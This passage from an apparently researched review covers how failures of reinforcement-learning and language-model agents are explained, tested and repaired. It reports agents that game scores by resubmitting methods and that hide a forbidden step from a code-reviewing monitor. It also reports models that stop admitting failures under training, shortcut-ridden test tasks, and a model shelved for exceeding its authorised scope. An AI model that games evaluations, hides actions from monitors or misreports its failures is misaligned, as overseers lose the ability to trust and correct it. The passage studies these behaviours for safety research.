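- In one situation where the agent's own health mattered, everyone who saw only the reward charts was wrong. The few correct answers from people with both explanations drew on the saliency maps as well.

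No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. People shown both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The researchers suggest showing explanations on demand, so that people who need more detail can get it and others aren't overloaded.

Combining explanations can still help if there are few cases to study. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which shows what happened after the agent's chosen action next to what would have happened after its second choice. Each comparison covers a few steps, and a summary shows the cases where the agent's values for the two outcomes differ most.

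In two studies with driving agents, laypeople used COViz, reward charts or both to work out how much weight each agent gave to speed, changing lanes and driving on the right. Those who saw both did best. The charts show the agent's expected rewards, and the COViz replays show what each choice leads to. Participants had to judge the agent's general preferences from selected examples, which may have been easier than predicting a new decision under time pressure.

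### What the studies leave untested

Saulières counted 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning published up to 2024. Only 55 tested their method on users, and only 55 compared its explanations with those of another method. He calls for more of both, along with common measures of quality and interfaces that people can use. Of the works he counted, 176 explained whole policies and 90 explained single actions, but only 13 explained sequences of actions. This shortage matters because failures often develop over many steps.

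Most participants in the user studies were laypeople judging agents in games or simple simulations. This was true of the xSRL and ACTER studies, and ACTER's explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. RLExplorer's study used practitioners, but they looked for programming faults in places the researchers had marked. A study of STARLA's failure rules with engineers has only been proposed.

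The studies also did not measure the decisions that matter for safety. Someone who predicts an agent's ordinary choices very well may still know nothing about a crash that happens once in 1,000 episodes. None of the studies described here asked safety engineers to approve or reject an agent, or checked whether developers who received an explanation retrained the agent more successfully.

Researchers could test in simulation whether explanations improve engineers' decisions about which agents to approve. They could train a set of agents, measure their failure rates with very large random samples, and give engineers a smaller set of test results for each agent. Half the engineers would also receive explanations. Researchers would then count how many unsafe agents each group approved and how many acceptable ones it rejected. If explanations only made engineers more willing to approve agents,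 they would approve more unsafe ones. In a similar test, operators could set limits on an agent's use, and researchers would measure how often it failed within those limits.

### What an explanation should supply

Hospital case reviews offer a useful model for reporting failures. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review failures and near misses of clinical AI case by case, as surgeons do with deaths and complications. Reviewers would trace each case from the patient's situation and the input data, through the system's output, how staff interpreted it and what they did, to what happened to the patient. They would also track whether anyone carried out the agreed corrections. According to the paper, such failures can be hard to reproduce, partly because suppliers update the systems.

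The table lists what an explanation of a failure should contain. A need counts as documented if practitioners asked for it or complained that it was missing. The others are inferences from experiments, safety engineering or what the decision requires.

| What to supply | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the terms of the domain | Documented | Practitioners told Wu and colleagues that abstract explanations confused users |
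| Reasons that match the agent's actual behaviour | Documented | They also complained of superficial and false explanations |
| The situations in which the explanation holds | Inference | They found that some methods failed in new situations, but did not ask for a warning |
| A short version, with details on demand | Inference | Too much information slowed people down in the study by Anderson and colleagues |
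| Frequency in the intended use | Inference | The number of failures a search finds is not a failure rate |
| Severity of the possible harm | Inference | A safety case has to start from hazards |
| A reproducible example, with the agent's version | Inference | *AI Morbidity and Mortality* describes the problem in medicine, and retraining can change which configurations fail |
| A suggested change | Partly documented | Practitioners used explanations to choose repairs, and one wanted help with the next step |
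| A test of whether the change worked | Inference | Retraining can replace old failures with new ones |

Frequency and severity are inferences mainly because the interviews concentrated on people who build agents. Interviews with safety engineers might well confirm them.

A made-up report on a highway-driving agent shows how these items fit together:

- **Condition:** the car is closing on a slower vehicle at more than 8 metres per second, with another car alongside.
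- **Frequency:** this happens on 1 trip in 500, and the agent crashes in 30% of those cases, or on 0.06% of all trips.
- **Severity:** a collision at motorway speed, with a risk of death.
- **Example:** a recorded crash, with the agent's version, the starting configuration and the random seed needed to replay it.
- **Suggested change:** increase the collision penalty, because the reward for speed currently outweighs it.
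- **Test:** rerun the known crashes, then measure the failure rate on a new random sample of trips.

A developer could start with the recorded crash and check whether the reward caused it. A safety engineer might find through random testing that the agent crashes on 0.1% of trips and that this condition accounts for 60% of those crashes. Even a perfect repair would leave a crash rate of 0.04%, which might still be too high.

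An operator mainly needs to know the condition under which the system fails, and to know it before the trip. A car closing at 8 metres per second on a slower vehicle 40 metres ahead reaches it in five seconds, which leaves no time to read an explanation.

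## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most methods for explaining failures come from work on agents that balance poles, drive simulated cars or play games. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models to carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor, a database or a web browser. A program called a harness passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results and determines when the run ends. The model and its harness make up the agent.

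The basic terms carry over easily. The state is everything the model has read and written so far in the task, the action is its next response, and an episode is one attempt at the task. A failure might be deleting a customer's records without permission. Four differences make the methods harder to apply:

- The state is text, which rarely repeats and has no position or speed to put in a rule. The model also chooses among an enormous number of possible responses, so there is no short list of Q-values to group, as there was for STARLA.
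- Another model often judges whether a run failed. Anyone can calculate whether a cart has crossed an edge, but whether an agent did more than its user authorised is a matter of judgement, and the judge can be wrong.
- The agent can describe its own failure, and the description may be false.
- Testers can rarely reset the environment exactly. They can give the model the same text again, but they can't unsend an email or make a customer reply in the same words. Researchers therefore mostly use simulated tools or closed-off computer systems that they can rebuild for each run.

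### Testing whether an explained failure recurs

Suppose an agent has to analyse a spreadsheet and save a report, and the report is missing at the end. The calculation may have been too hard, or the agent may have finished it and stopped without saving. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, present a tool that tests such explanations. A language model reads the record of the failed run and writes an explanation in four parts:

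- the error: the agent never saves the report
- the point in the task where it happens: after the calculation
- the trigger, meaning the condition that brings it out: the task requires a file
- the corrective action: write the file

ProbeAgent then builds new tasks, called siblings, that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. For instance, the spreadsheet might become a database. The same agent attempts each sibling, usually three times, and a judge model decides whether the same error has recurred. If the agent has attempted at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent classes it as a behaviour of the agent rather than a difficulty of one task.

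The researchers had 239 proposed explanations and tested 119 of them before the search budget ran out:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings | 20 |
| Error recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Error recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough siblings described an error that never recurred. A developer who retrained an agent on every plausible explanation would therefore spend much of the effort on errors that may occur in only one task.

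The test does not measure how often an error occurs. A sibling counts if the error occurs in just one of three attempts, so an error that appears in 30% of runs has about a 73% chance of recurring in at least two of three siblings. The test also does not establish the cause. If the missing report is attributed to a long calculation, but the agent also fails to save after short ones, the error could still recur in every sibling with a long calculation and appear to confirm the explanation. Testers would also have to remove the suspected trigger and see whether the error stops, much as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun.

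### Grouping failures into modes

ProbeAgent groups failures by their explanations. It turns each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and links explanations whose numbers are similar, asking the judge model about uncertain pairs. Links alone can form chains whose ends have little in common, a problem that STARLA avoided with its buckets. ProbeAgent instead requires that

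average similarity within the group − highest similarity to any outside failure ≥ μ

where μ is a margin the user sets. If a group breaks this condition, ProbeAgent removes its weakest links until the group splits. Without the condition, 650 of 961 failures ended up in a single group. Finally, a model writes a description that must fit every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it.

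Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and harness and grouped them under 536 descriptions. One describes agents that plan a tool call but never make it. Two people who checked 30 failures accepted the assigned description 90% of the time and rejected a similar but wrong one 83% of the time. Agreement was 88.5% in a larger check, but GPT-5.6 Sol both assigned the descriptions and confirmed them. Each description covers only about two failures on average, so many rest on one or two examples.

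In 565 of 1,451 attempts to build a test task, a reviewing model found a shortcut that would let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Retraining an agent on such a task could teach it the shortcut. The researchers did not retrain any agents on the failures they found.

Developers can also use explained failures without retraining. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) record each recurring mistake with its suspected cause and a correction, then add these records to the agent's instructions. These records and records of successful strategies, taken from easier puzzles, together raised the success rate on a harder physics puzzle from 11% to 44%. The model's weights do not change, so a developer can remove a bad lesson by deleting its record.

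### Choosing which response to train

Developers who know that an agent fails in a multi-step task still have to choose which of its responses to train. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) studies this choice using tasks in which something the agent needs is missing at first. For example, a user might ask for a flight before the booking tool is available. The agent should wait, or at most look up flights, until a message announces the tool, and then book the flight. The researchers call the response before the announcement the decision turn and the response after it the recovery turn.

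They score a response with a local label, such as whether the agent made the right call within the next turn or two. A step is worth training if it meets three conditions:

- The label captures everything about the response that affects the final outcome.
- Some response would earn a clearly higher label, on average, than a reference policy now earns.
- The responses the agent actually gives differ in their average label.

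The third condition is stricter than requiring a mixture of successes and failures. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two responses and succeeds half the time. If one response always works and the other never does, training can reinforce the better one. If each works half the time, the results look just as mixed, but the difference is luck and there is nothing to learn. The researchers separate the two cases with a standard identity:

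Var(z) = Var[ Q(a) ] + E[ Var(z | a) ]

Here z is the label and Q(a) is its average after response a. The first term on the right is the variance due to the agent's choice of response, and the second is the variance due to later events. Both made-up cases have a total variance of 0.25, but the choice accounts for all of it in the first case and none of it in the second. To estimate the terms, the researchers fix the conversation before the response, sample several responses, and rerun the continuation several times after each.

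Karino and colleagues computed the same kind of variance from the agent's Q-values, whereas reruns measure actual outcomes. Critical-State RL also weights each response by how often the agent gives it, so if the agent makes the same mistake every time, the variance is zero and the method skips that step, even though a better response exists.

The variance V due to the agent's choice also limits how much a small amount of training can achieve:

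largest gain in the average label ≈ √(2εV)

where ε is how far training may move the response probabilities, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. On the missing-tool task, V was 0.0267 for the recovery turn and 0.0103 for the decision turn. With ε = 0.01, the largest gains are about 0.023 and 0.014.

Chen and colleagues tested these choices by training Google's Gemma 4 model on one turn at a time:

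| Missing item | Turn trained | V | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Recovery (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Tool | Decision | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Detail of the request | Decision (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Detail of the request | Recovery | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

The selected turn did better on both tasks, but the evidence is much stronger for the missing-tool task. On the other task, the gain is about eight of 200 test cases. The researchers repeated training four times for the selected turns but report only one result for each alternative.

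Training the model to imitate correct responses at the recovery turn instead lowered its accuracy on the missing-tool task to 6 points below its starting level. The model used the tool too readily and no longer waited when it should. A test limited to the trained response would miss this kind of new failure.

These scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show whether training made unauthorised actions less common. The best turn to train also depends on the model. Nvidia's Nemotron model was 4.4 points more accurate on the missing-tool task after training at the decision turn.

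### Whether the agent admits failure

If an agent reliably reported its own failures, developers could start from its reports when explaining them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this behaviour survives reinforcement learning. In their main task, a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught small models to admit when an attempt had failed, then trained them with a reward only for correct answers. They repeated this many times and measured the share of failures that each resulting model admitted. They also trained a larger model, using its instructions to request failure reports instead of teaching it to make them beforehand.

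| Model | Training runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 20 | 34% to 49% | 26% to 90% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion weights | 20 | 38% to 49% | 7% to 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 8 | 30% to 62% | 6% to 63% |

Half of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen models admitted more failures than the model they started from, and half admitted fewer, so the reward did not consistently train honesty away. It left the behaviour unconstrained, and very small differences could change it. Changing only how the computer divided up the calculation, which affects rounding, moved the admission rate from 19% to 85%.

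The frequency of a harmless phrase drifted in the same way. Models that had learned to say "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to use it ended up saying it from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after training.

This instability can mislead an operator who relies on an agent's own account of its failures. Suppose two versions of an agent each fail in 500 of 10,000 tasks, but one reports 90% of its failures and the other reports 26%. An operator who counts reported failures will see 450 for the first version and 130 for the second, so the less honest version will appear to fail less than a third as often. Failure rules learned from those reports would also miss the kinds of failure the agent tends not to report. Developers therefore need to check the agent's account against an independent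 record, such as a log of its tool calls, and repeat the check after every retraining.

Feng and colleagues made the rate at which models admit failure more stable by penalising departures from the starting policy in failed attempts. Among models with 7 billion weights, the penalty cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 28 to 9 percentage points, and the models solved slightly more problems. On a route-finding task, however, a smaller model solved about 8 percentage points fewer. The penalty preserves what the starting model already does, so it is useful only if that model reports failures well. Rewarding honest reports is more direct, but Feng and colleagues found that a reward cannot bring back reports that the model has stopped producing altogether.

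Their models were small by current standards and solved puzzles rather than doing long tasks with tools. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. The results don't estimate admission rates in deployed agents, but they are a reason to measure them.

### From a known failure to a training fix

Developers may also want to automate fixes for known failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce known safety failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a later, larger test, run in a research programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The test covered ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

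Five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each received a description of the behaviour to fix and the target model's scores on three to five tests, but no examples from the tests. It proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, and saw the new scores before trying again. Each test received a score for the share of the possible improvement that training had achieved:

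share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. Most gains also appeared in longer simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement did not carry over when the agents optimised a single test, so the variety of the tests mattered.

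This is stronger evidence that a repair can work on unseen cases than most retraining studies provide. There is weaker evidence on whether the repair causes new failures, because each method was checked on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions rather than on other kinds of unsafe behaviour. In a separate experiment, though, agents reduced all ten failures together in two larger models. None of this tests whether diagnosing the cause helps, since the agents started from a description of the behaviour.

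The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison is uneven, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

Monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the model that reviewed their code. The researchers excluded these runs, but the remaining runs may include cheating that was not detected.

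*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even honest automated research can contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply that this danger is greatest where human judgement determines success, whereas their work uses fixed tests. The quality of those tests is therefore critical, and ProbeAgent's many faulty tasks show how easily a test can reward the wrong behaviour.

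The report first appeared on Anthropic's research blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Reliably" may be too strong, because Anthropic notes in its summary that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because of the drift that Feng and colleagues observed.

### Release and training decisions in 2026

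Findings about failures also changed what developers released in 2026. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes one such change, an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that it paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving its agents. It used the time to improve isolation and monitoring and to strengthen its alignment training and thresholds. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

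A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

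The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports Jain's remark that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model persistent and keeping it from continuing without permission. An evaluation that counted only completed tasks could have favoured the model for the persistence that caused concern.

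OpenAI shelved only GPT-6.1 Astra. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost* (2026) reports that the company launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reports that it also plans to build later GPT-6 models on the same base as Astra. The press reports do not name the two evaluations or give failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem was. Still, they show that a developer can act on a finding about how a model fails, even when the model has become more capable.

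### How much carries over

The case for using the older methods on language-model agents is that their logic is not specific to control tasks, such as those with carts or cars. Critical-State RL took a measure from control tasks, made two changes and used it successfully on text. ProbeAgent, like STARLA, searches for failures, reruns the agent and groups what it finds. The upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n tests without a failure also applies to language-model agents.

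With a language-model agent, this limit also depends on the judge. If the judge detects only a share r of failures, the limit becomes 3/(n × r). After 3,000 runs that the judge passes, the limit is 0.1% if the judge detects every failure, but 0.2% if it misses half of them. The runs can also use a lot of compute. In ProbeAgent's replays, agents read an average of between 112,000 and 3.49 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run, depending on the model and harness. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take between about 340 million and 10 billion tokens.

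Evidence about one language-model agent may be of little use for predicting how the next will fail. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of agents that differed only in model version or harness, and five pairs shared no group of failures. The searches were not exhaustive, so they may have missed some shared failures. Still, a developer who builds a new model on an old base can reuse the earlier tests but cannot assume that the earlier results still hold.
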